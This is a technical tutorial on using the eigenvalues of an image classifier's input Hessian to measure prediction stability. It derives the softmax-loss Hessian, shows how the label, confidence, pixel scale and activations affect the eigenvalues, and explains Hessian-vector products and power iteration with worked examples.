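# Input-Hessian eigenvalues as a measure of how stable an image classifier's predictions are

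## What the input Hessian measures

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". The label should stay the same when the picture changes slightly. For most small changes it does, but someone who knows the network can usually alter it with a change too small to see. The input Hessian describes how the classifier behaves very close to one picture. It is the matrix of second derivatives, with respect to the pixels, of a single number that the classifier produces. Its largest eigenvalue is the number's greatest upward curvature in any direction.

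### From pixels to a label

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a vector of d = 3hw numbers between 0 and 1, which give the red, green and blue intensities at each position. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 images, so d = 3,072. The Inception network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 by 299 images, so d = 268,203. From here on, "pixel" means one of these d entries. An image is a point in d-dimensional space, and a change to the image is a step away from that point.

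The network passes the vector through a series of layers, whose adjustable numbers are the weights. The last layer gives one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 2.14 if the second is. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small over a large set of labelled images.

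The margin between two classes is the difference between their logits, here 2 for the first class over the second. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(margin), whatever the other logits are. The predicted label changes where the margin between the two leading classes passes through zero, and the images where this margin is zero form the decision boundary. Both classes have a probability of about one half there if no third class has appreciable probability.

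### Adversarial images and three attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter a network's prediction. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". An adversarial image is a clean image (an unmodified one from the data set) plus a small deliberate change δ that makes the classifier mislabel it. Two common measures of the size of δ are the L2 distance, which is its Euclidean length, and the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 8/255 (about 0.03) and an L2 distance of about 1.74.

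Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A small shift can be enough to change the prediction because the effects of the pixel changes add up. If a logit were a linear function of the pixels with coefficients of average size m, the step could change it by εmd, which grows with the number of pixel values d. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1, this is 9.6. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, the average effect on the logit is zero, and its typical size (for coefficients of equal magnitude) is only about 0.17, since most of the contributions cancel. With ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, FGSM raised one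 convolutional network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. If a step takes the image outside the permitted range around the original, the attacker moves it back into that range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from many random points in the range and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They therefore proposed PGD as the standard attack for anyone who uses only gradients.

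Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works. In its L2 form the attacker picks a target class and minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(−m, −κ)

where m is now the target class's margin over its nearest rival at the changed image, c is a constant that the attacker tunes, and κ is the attack confidence. Once m reaches κ, a larger margin earns nothing more, and the first term pulls the image back towards the original. With κ = 0, the setting that Carlini and Wagner used in their main experiments, the result therefore tends to lie barely across the decision boundary. A larger κ puts it further in. Despite its name, attack confidence is a gap between logits and has no upper limit. In the case of two classes, κ = 0 allows a softmax confidence of one half, and κ = 10 demands more than 0.9999. The attack also has an untargeted version, in which any wrong class will do; the *Adversarial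 Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, includes it.

### The function near one image

The gradient and the Hessian come from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function close to a point by simpler terms. Let f be a function that takes an image and returns one number. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, take f to be the confidence of a single class; others take the loss. For a small step δ away from the image x,

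f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g has one entry per pixel, the rate at which f changes as that pixel alone increases. The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian H is the rate at which the i-th entry of g changes as pixel j alone increases. The gradient term describes the slope of f at x, and the Hessian term describes how that slope changes as the input moves away from x.

An image of two pixels is enough to see both at work. Let

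f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + ½x₂²

and take the image (0.2, 0.1), where f is 0.085. The gradient is (x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁ + x₂), which is (0.5, 0.7) at this image. Differentiating once more gives a Hessian with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Multiplying this Hessian by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −2. If both pixels brighten together, f bends upward. If one brightens as the other darkens, f bends downward. Three steps of the same length, 0.1, have these effects:

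| Direction of the step | Gradient term | Hessian term | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels up, along (1, 1) | +0.085 | +0.020 | +0.105 |
| First up, second down, along (1, −1) | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| First pixel only | +0.050 | +0.005 | +0.055 |

The third direction is a mixture of the two eigenvectors, and its curvature of 1 lies between their eigenvalues. The expansion is exact here because f is quadratic, but for a real network it holds only close to the image.

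Two properties of the Hessian term will matter for random noise. First, it grows with the square of the step length, so doubling the step doubles the gradient term and quadruples the Hessian term. In the first row of the table, the gradient term is about four times as large as the Hessian term at a length of 0.1, and the two become equal at about 0.42. Second, the Hessian term has the same value for δ and −δ, while the gradient term changes sign. Noise that is equally likely to push in either direction therefore cancels the gradient term on average, but not the Hessian term.

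For a step of length r, the gradient term can raise f by at most r‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The Hessian term can raise it by at most ½r²λ, where λ is the top eigenvalue, because λ is the largest value that δᵀHδ/δᵀδ can take. Dziedzic and Krishnan use ‖g‖ and λ, which are both worst cases over all directions, to measure how unstable a prediction is. How far the Hessian term can lower f depends instead on the smallest eigenvalue, which is −2 in the example.

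For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries and 3,072 eigenvalues. Software can find the largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the Hessian of the loss and observed that only a few of its eigenvalues are large. When only a few are large, f bends strongly along those few directions and is close to straight along nearly all the others.

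### Input Hessian and weight Hessian

In much of the machine-learning literature, "Hessian" means the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It has one row and column per weight, and researchers usually compute it for the average loss over many images, so it describes the model as a whole. The input Hessian contains the second derivatives with respect to the image's pixels, with the weights held fixed. It has one row and column per pixel and differs from image to image.

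The weight Hessian describes how flat a minimum is. Training ends at weights where the loss is low, and the loss around that point can be flat (small eigenvalues) or sharp (large ones). *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) traces the view that flat minima generalise better to new data back to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Later work, summarised in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), includes sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks flat minima. Flatness in this sense means that small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and it doesn't measure the effect of small changes to an image.

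Yao and colleagues give a least-squares example in which the weight Hessian and the input Hessian are unrelated, so the second can't be calculated from the first. The model has one weight θ and one input x, and the loss for a target y is (θx − y)². The second derivative of the loss is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2θ² with respect to the input, so the weight curvature depends only on the input and the input curvature only on the weight. (Yao and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) If x stays at 0.1 and θ rises from 1 to 10, the weight curvature stays at 0.02 while the input curvature rises from 2 to 200.

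The top eigenvalues of the weight Hessian and the input Hessian can move in opposite directions in real networks too. Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update). As the batch size increased from 32 to 512, the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian on test data rose from about 45 to 886, while that of the input Hessian fell from about 235 to 100.

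More recent theory connects flatness in weight space to the input Hessian, under conditions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) derive that training with a larger constant learning rate, which favours flatter regions of weight space, leads on average to an input Hessian whose top eigenvalue is roughly no larger, and often smaller. The derivation assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable in both weights and inputs, and that a certain ratio, summed over the network's layers, does not fall as the learning rate rises. The connection thus depends on how training arrived at the weights, and the least-squares example remains correct for weights in general, so an eigenvalue from a paper on flat minima can't replace measuring the input Hessian at an image.

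Dziedzic and Krishnan applied the second-order analysis of Yao and colleagues to the input. They report that the eigenvalues of the input Hessian are, on average, about ten times larger at adversarial images than at clean ones. They take this to suggest that predictions at adversarial images are less stable, so random noise can easily change them, while clean images keep their correct labels under a little noise.

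## Choosing the function, label and pixel scale to differentiate

A Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a function with a single output. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, ten softmax probabilities and a different loss for each possible label, so "the input Hessian at this image" is undefined until you choose one of them. Different choices can give very different eigenvalues. At an image on the decision boundary, the loss Hessian can have a top eigenvalue of 25 while the Hessians of the confidence and every logit have a top eigenvalue of 0.

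### Logits

A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For small enough changes to an image, every unit in the network stays on or stays off. The "on" units pass their values along unchanged and the "off" units pass nothing, so what remains of the network is a chain of multiplications and additions. *Near* the image x, the logits are therefore

z(x) = Jx + b

where b is a constant vector and J is the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel (10 × 3,072 for CIFAR-10). Row k of J is the gradient of logit zₖ. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so the input Hessian of any logit is a matrix of zeros. The exceptions are images at which some unit's input is exactly zero, and these make up a vanishing share of all images. Mathematicians say that the Hessian is zero "almost everywhere".

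Logits can have zero curvature at an image and still bend nearby. For example, with one pixel, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has slope −1 to the left of zero, slope +1 to the right, and a second derivative of zero on both sides. The logits of a ReLU network change slope only at kinks like this one, which exact second derivatives miss. Finite-difference curvature, which compares the gradients at two nearby images, can detect them.

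Some researchers avoid the zero second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. A common choice is softplus, ln(1 + exp(βa))/β for a unit with input a. Its second derivative peaks at β/4, so the eigenvalues of a logit's Hessian then depend on the researcher's choice of β. The replacement can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Mehrpanah and colleagues made it in a trained ResNet-50, validation accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. They instead differentiate the negative log-probability of a class, which is the cross-entropy loss with that class as the label and has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network.

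### The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss

Write the loss for label y in terms of the logits:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Let tᵢ be 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Differentiating L with respect to one logit gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

Differentiating again removes tᵢ, which is a constant, and leaves the derivatives of the softmax probabilities:

∂²L/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise

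In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) also derives. To get from logits to pixels, apply the chain rule. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is Jᵀ(p − t), and differentiating it once more gives

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ)∇²zₖ

The part with J in it is the softmax term, and the sum is the logit-curvature term. In a ReLU network every ∇²zₖ is zero, so only the softmax term is left:

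H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) gives this closed form, with W in place of Jᵀ, for networks with piecewise linear activations.

The formula is easier to read once a step δ is put into it. The step changes the logits by v = Jδ, and

δᵀHδ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), which deals with weights rather than pixels, also identifies diag(p) − ppᵀ as the covariance matrix of a random draw of one class. Take the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example, with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A step that raises only the first logit by 1 gives a variance of 0.115. A step that raises all three by 1 gives a variance of zero and leaves every probability unchanged.

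Since a variance can't be negative, H has no negative eigenvalues. Yao and colleagues prove this for networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations, and they allow batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by constants once training is over. Their proof uses the rows of diag(p) − ppᵀ, each of which has a positive diagonal entry, negative entries elsewhere, and a sum of zero. A symmetric matrix with such rows has no negative eigenvalues, and multiplying by Jᵀ and J can't introduce any. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reaches the same conclusion through Gershgorin's circle theorem, which locates eigenvalues from the sizes of the entries in each row. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also covers two-class networks with a single logit and a sigmoid in place of the softmax.

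Yao and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't make the loss convex, so the loss may still bend downward between two images. The kinks are again the reason. For example, a margin of −|x| has no curvature on either side of x = 0, but it rises until x = 0 and then falls. The loss for the class that a higher margin favours falls and then rises, while the loss for the other class peaks at x = 0, although its second derivative is positive everywhere else.

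The variance formula also limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so with c classes only c − 1 independent changes to the logits can matter, and the rank of H is at most c − 1. Yao and colleagues state the bound as c, but the zero row sums in their proof lower it by one. For a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are therefore zero, which fits the observation by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that only a few are large. The zero eigenvalues also make H impossible to invert, which complicates its use in attacks. Yao and colleagues tried a version of FGSM that first multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of H. It was weaker than plain FGSM, leaving an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 29.6% accuracy instead of 15.3%, and they name the low rank as one possible cause.

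### The label drops out

In a ReLU network, the label affects the loss and its gradient but not its Hessian. With logits 4, 2 and 0, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are (−0.13, 0.12, 0.02) if the label is the first class and (0.87, −0.88, 0.02) if it is the second. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is the same in both cases. The true and predicted labels differ at an adversarial image, but either can be used because both give the same eigenvalue.

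The Fisher information matrix also helps explain why. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* defines it as the average of ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ over classes k, weighted by the model's probabilities pₖ.

That average multiplies out to Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, so the definition in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) covers all the labels and doesn't require choosing one. The identity also connects papers that use different names. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) uses the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information at an image, which for a ReLU network is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian.

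### Two classes and the effect of confidence

With two classes the variance is p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)², and v₁ − v₂ is the change in the margin m. The Hessian becomes

H = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ

It has one nonzero eigenvalue, in the direction of the margin gradient ∇m:

λ = p(1 − p)‖∇m‖²

The eigenvalue is the product of two factors, one that grows with how fast the margin changes with the pixels and one that grows as the confidence approaches one half. Suppose the margin gradient has length 10 at four images that differ only in confidence. If the margin stays linear, each image's distance to the decision boundary is its margin divided by 10.

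| Confidence p | Margin | Distance to boundary | Top eigenvalue of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The logits are equally sensitive to the pixels in all four rows. As confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the distance to the boundary roughly triples, while the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 90. The eigenvalue correctly ranks these images by how close they are to a change of label, but it greatly exaggerates the differences. For example, an image at the boundary has ten times the eigenvalue of one with a confidence of 0.974.

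Something similar holds for more classes. The variance of the logit changes is at most their average squared distance from the change in the leading logit. If p₁ is the confidence, and no margin between the predicted class and another has a gradient longer than M, it follows that

λ ≤ (1 − p₁)M²

With M = 10 and a confidence of 0.99, the top eigenvalue can't exceed 1, however many classes there are.

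Yao and colleagues measured a gap of the expected kind. With the same weights, their CIFAR-10 network trained with a batch size of 32 had a top eigenvalue of about 235 on test images but only 3.4 on training images. They had trained it until the training loss was 0.001 or less, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.999 on a typical training image, but it classified only 77% of the test images correctly. Higher confidence on the training images would lower the eigenvalue there, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the margin gradients may also differ between the two sets.

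Anyone comparing two groups of images should therefore report their confidences alongside their eigenvalues. In the two-class case, dividing λ by p(1 − p) gives ‖∇m‖², which doesn't depend on confidence. Multiplying all the logits by a constant also changes the eigenvalue without changing any predicted label, which complicates comparisons between models.

### Differentiating the confidence

Dziedzic and Krishnan set out their theory for the confidence of one class rather than for the loss. With two classes, the confidence is an S-shaped function of the margin. It bends upward below one half, runs straight through one half, and bends downward above it. Its Hessian is

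p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) ∇m ∇mᵀ

For a margin gradient of length 10, the eigenvalues are:

| Confidence of predicted class | Nonzero eigenvalue, predicted class | Largest eigenvalue, predicted class | Largest eigenvalue, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.79 | −9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 0.9 | −7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | −0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

The curvature of the confidence is zero at the decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small step can change the label. The gradient does reflect this instability, since its length, p(1 − p)‖∇m‖, falls from 2.5 at the boundary to 0.1 at a confidence of 0.99. For the predicted class, the largest eigenvalue is also zero at every confidence, because the only nonzero eigenvalue is negative.

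This also holds with more than two classes. For any step in a ReLU network, let vᵢ be the change in class i's logit minus the change in the predicted class's logit. This subtraction doesn't affect the probabilities. Let S be the sum of pᵢvᵢ² over the other classes and μ the sum of pᵢvᵢ over them. The second-order change in the confidence p₁ is then half of p₁(2μ² − S). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, μ² is at most (1 − p₁)S, so 2μ² − S is at most (1 − 2p₁)S. The second-order change therefore can't be positive in any direction once the confidence reaches one half.

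Dziedzic and Krishnan computed their eigenvalues on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the standard ResNet-18 is a ReLU network. If they had used the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the predicted class's confidence, as a reader of their theory might assume, nearly every clean image would have scored zero and a tenfold ratio would have been meaningless. They do not name the function in their account of the experiment, but they describe the work as an extension of the analysis by Yao and colleagues, who differentiated the loss, so the loss is the most likely candidate. The confidence of another class, or the eigenvalue of largest absolute size, would also have given nonzero numbers.

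### Signed and absolute eigenvalues

The Hessian of the two-pixel function from the previous section has eigenvalues 4 and −2. Negating the function changes them to −4 and 2, so the largest signed eigenvalue drops from 4 to 2 while the largest absolute eigenvalue stays at 4.

Which eigenvalue to use depends on which change matters. For the loss, the concern is an increase, so the largest signed eigenvalue is the natural choice. The smallest eigenvalue is the relevant one for the confidence of the predicted class, or its margin over a rival, because the concern there is a decrease. The largest absolute eigenvalue limits how much the gradient can change over a short step. Mehrpanah and colleagues use it because they study attribution maps, which are pictures built from the gradient that mark the pixels a prediction depends on. For the loss of a ReLU network, the largest signed and largest absolute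 eigenvalues are equal because no eigenvalue is negative.

### Pixel scale

Software may store pixel values as integers from 0 to 255 or as fractions from 0 to 1. Converting from fractions to integers makes every step 255 times longer but leaves the change in the function the same, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of 255 and the Hessian by 255² (65,025). An eigenvalue of 25 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.00038 on the 0-to-255 scale. The Hessian term ½r²λ stays the same. For example, a step of length 0.5 along the top eigenvector on the 0-to-1 scale has length 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and it contributes 3.1 to the loss on both.

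Changing the pixel scale doesn't affect the ratio between two images' eigenvalues, because it multiplies both by the same factor. Thresholds and comparisons with eigenvalues from other papers are valid only if the pixel scale is the same. Dziedzic and Krishnan define images as integers from 0 to 255 and later describe the usual conversion to the 0-to-1 range, but they don't say which scale their eigenvalues use, so their tenfold ratio can be checked against other work but not the eigenvalues themselves.

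Many pipelines also standardise images by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an eigenvalue of 25 becomes 1.6 in standardised units. If the channels have different standard deviations, the factor depends on how the eigenvector is spread over the colours, so even the ratio between two images' eigenvalues can shift slightly. The simplest remedy is to treat standardisation as the network's first layer and differentiate with respect to the pixels that go into it.

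### Geometric curvature

Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the Hessian to a different notion of curvature. They picture the function as a surface whose height above each image is f, and divide each eigenvalue by a factor that depends on the gradient g:

κ = λ / √(1 + ‖g‖²)

A steep surface thus counts as less curved than a level one with the same second derivatives. They apply the formula to a logit, but it can also be computed for the loss. The table reuses the two-class example, with the predicted class as the label, so the loss gradient has length 10(1 − p).

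| Confidence | λ | Length of loss gradient | κ, pixels from 0 to 1 | κ × 100,000, pixels from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 4.9 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 6.4 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.5 |

The order of two images by geometric curvature can depend on the pixel units. On the 0-to-1 scale, the image with a confidence of 0.9 has the highest curvature. On the 0-to-255 scale, the gradients are so small that the divisor is close to 1, and the image on the boundary has the highest curvature. Changing the units never changes the order by plain eigenvalues, as long as all pixels share one scale. Using geometric curvature also makes the measure depend on the label again, because the loss gradient does.

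The formula also differs from the textbook curvature of a graph y = f(x), which is f″/(1 + f′²)^(3/2). Mehrpanah and colleagues use an exponent of 1/2 instead of 3/2, which amounts to measuring a step by its length in pixels rather than along the surface. The two formulas agree for directions at right angles to the gradient. In the two-class example the eigenvector lies along the gradient, and the textbook formula gives 0.19, 3.2 and 0.98 for the three rows on the 0-to-1 scale, so the image on the boundary now has the lowest value. A reported "curvature", unlike an eigenvalue, is therefore ambiguous without its formula.

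### Smooth activations

Many newer networks use activations without a kink. GELU, the default in vision transformers, multiplies a unit's input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. With such activations the logits have curvature of their own. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, work it out for a network with one hidden layer and one logit, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where W₁ and w₂ are the weights and σ is the activation:

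∇²f = W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit adds curvature along its own weight vector, in proportion to the second derivative of the activation at that unit's input. The sign of this curvature depends on the unit's outgoing weight, so the eigenvalues can be positive or negative. The Hessian can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are hidden units, up to the number of pixels.

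Singla and colleagues ranked four smooth activations by their largest second derivative. LiSHT had the highest, 2 at zero, followed by GELU (0.80), Mish and SiLU (0.5). They trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial images with each activation and measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on a batch of test images. The eigenvalues were larger for activations with larger maximum second derivatives. Networks that are otherwise identical in architecture can therefore differ in input curvature because of their activations.

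For the loss, smooth activations bring back the logit-curvature term, Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ)∇²zₖ. The Hessian can now have negative eigenvalues, its rank can exceed c − 1, and it depends on the label. With two classes and the predicted class as the label, it is

H = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²m

and with the other class as the label, it is

H = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ + p ∇²m

Suppose the confidence is 0.99, the margin gradient has length 10, and ∇²m has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 20, in a direction perpendicular to the gradient. The loss Hessian then has eigenvalues of 0.99 and −0.2 with the predicted label, and 0.99 and 19.8 with the other label, so its top eigenvalue is 0.99 or 19.8 depending on the label. This matters most at a confidently misclassified adversarial image, where the true label and the predicted label are both plausible choices.

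Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the logit-curvature term as negligible when the label is the most probable class and its probability is close to 1. In the two-class formula, however, the logit-curvature and softmax terms both shrink by the same factor of 1 − p, so the first is negligible beside the second only if ∇²m is also small compared with ∇m ∇mᵀ. They cite measurements in which the softmax term accounts for most of the largest eigenvalues, but they state this result for the Hessian with respect to the weights. Computing the full Hessian is safer than relying on the closed form for networks with GELU activations. The same is true for transformers in general, because their attention layers contain a softmax and so aren't piecewise linear even with ReLU units.

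### What a report of an eigenvalue must state

A reader can reproduce or compare a top eigenvalue only if the report gives:

1. the function (loss, logit, margin or confidence) and the class or label it refers to, including the label used at adversarial images;
2. whether the eigenvalue is the largest signed, the largest absolute or the smallest one, and the formula for any division by the gradient;
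3. the range of the pixel values, and whether the derivatives are taken before or after standardisation;
4. the network's activations, and any that the experimenter replaced for the measurement;
5. the confidence at each image, or its distribution over each group of images.

A sufficient description might read: "We report the largest signed eigenvalue of the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, using the true label, with respect to pixel values between 0 and 1, before standardisation. The network is a ResNet-18 with its original ReLU activations. Its median confidence is 0.99 on clean images and 0.55 on adversarial ones."

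## Computing the top eigenvalue for one image

The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries and takes up 38 MB in single precision. A computer can store that, but calculating it one column at a time takes 3,072 derivative calculations per image. A 224 by 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values, so its Hessian has about 23 billion entries and takes up some 90 GB. The usual methods therefore find the top eigenvalue without building the matrix, by multiplying the Hessian by a few dozen vectors.

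### Hessian-vector products

Let v be a vector with one entry per pixel. The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in the direction v.

Software can compute Hv exactly by double backpropagation. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the network's output back to its input, and one run of it is called a backward pass. The software computes the gradient g, takes its dot product with v to get a single number s, and differentiates s with respect to the pixels while holding v constant. For the two-pixel function ½x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + ½x₂² and v = (1, 1), s is (x₁ + 3x₂) + (3x₁ + x₂), or 4x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient of s is (4, 4), the same result as multiplying the Hessian by v directly.

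In PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, this takes three lines. Here x is a batch of images with gradient tracking switched on, y holds their labels, and v has the same shape as x:

```
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x, create_graph=True)
Hv, = torch.autograd.grad(g, x, grad_outputs=v, retain_graph=True)
```

Only the last line has to run again for a new v. The loss is a sum over images, so each image in the batch gets its own product with its own v, provided the network processes the images independently.

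Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to multiply the weight Hessian by a vector v exactly, with about as much computation as a gradient takes. He replaced the weights w with w + rv and differentiated every equation of backpropagation with respect to r at r = 0. He credits Werbos (1988) with the version that backpropagates through g · v, where g is the gradient. Both methods give the same product, and the argument also holds for pixels in place of weights.

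A difference of gradients gives an approximate product without any second derivatives:

Hv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h

Each product requires one extra gradient, since ∇L(x) can be reused. The step length h has to be small for the approximation to hold, but Pearlmutter warns that a very small h causes rounding errors, both in adding hv to x and in subtracting two nearly equal gradients. For example, if v has length 1 and 3,072 entries, a typical entry has size about 0.018. With h = 10⁻⁶, a positive entry of that size should raise a pixel value of 0.5 by about 0.000000018, but single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the value stays at 0.5.

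### How the result depends on h

If the aim is the exact second derivative, a finite h is just a source of error. *Curvature Propagation Appendix* calls the finite-difference approximation "unreliable" and recommends exact products.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately use a finite h in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Exact second derivatives miss the kinks of a ReLU network, and an attack can cross many of them. The difference between the gradients at x and x + hv includes the effect of every kink between those points, so it measures how the slope changes over a distance relevant to an attack.

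The result can depend strongly on h. For the one-pixel function |x| at x = 0.1, with the step taken to the left, the estimated curvature is zero while h is below 0.1, because the step doesn't reach the kink at zero. The estimate jumps to about 20 when the step crosses the kink, then falls as 2/h, to 10 at h = 0.2 and 2 at h = 1.

The softmax adds another dependence. The table uses the two-class loss with a margin gradient of length 10 and the predicted class as the label. One image has a confidence of 0.99 and lies 0.46 from the decision boundary, and the other lies on the boundary. Each step is along the margin gradient, and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

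| h | Confidence 0.99, step towards the boundary | Confidence 0.99, step away from it | Image on the boundary, step towards the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 0.20 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.10 | 5.0 |

The exact curvature of the loss is 25 times as large at the boundary image as at the confident one. With h = 0.5, the measured curvature is larger at the confident image, because a step of that length crosses the boundary, where the loss curves most. A ratio of curvatures between two groups of images can therefore depend on h as much as on the images.

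With a large h, the result also depends on the sign of v, as the two columns for the confident image show. A matrix can't behave this way, so the result is only loosely an "eigenvalue", and an iterative method may not settle on one value. Subtracting the gradient at x − hv from the gradient at x + hv and dividing by 2h averages the two directions (6.0 for the confident image at h = 0.5). This removes the dependence on sign, but the result still isn't exactly linear in v.

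Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state h only for the curvature penalty they add in training, not for the eigenvalues they plot. For CIFAR-10, the penalty's h is 1.5 with pixels from 0 to 255, or about 0.006 on the 0-to-1 scale. Anyone who uses finite differences should report h with its pixel scale and repeat the measurement at several values of h to check whether the conclusion holds.

### Power iteration

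Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute size using only Hessian-vector products:

1. Pick a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute w = Hv.
3. Record the estimate λ = v · w.
4. Stop if λ differs from the previous estimate by less than 0.01% of its own size.
5. Otherwise set v = w/‖w‖ and return to step 2.

It works because any v is a mixture of eigenvectors, and multiplying by H scales each part of the mixture by its own eigenvalue. The part with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest. The following table applies it to the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 3), starting from (1, 0):

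| Product | v | Hv | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 4 |
| 2 | (0.970, 0.243) | (4.123, 1.698) | 4.41 |
| 3 | (0.925, 0.381) | (4.079, 2.067) | 4.56 |
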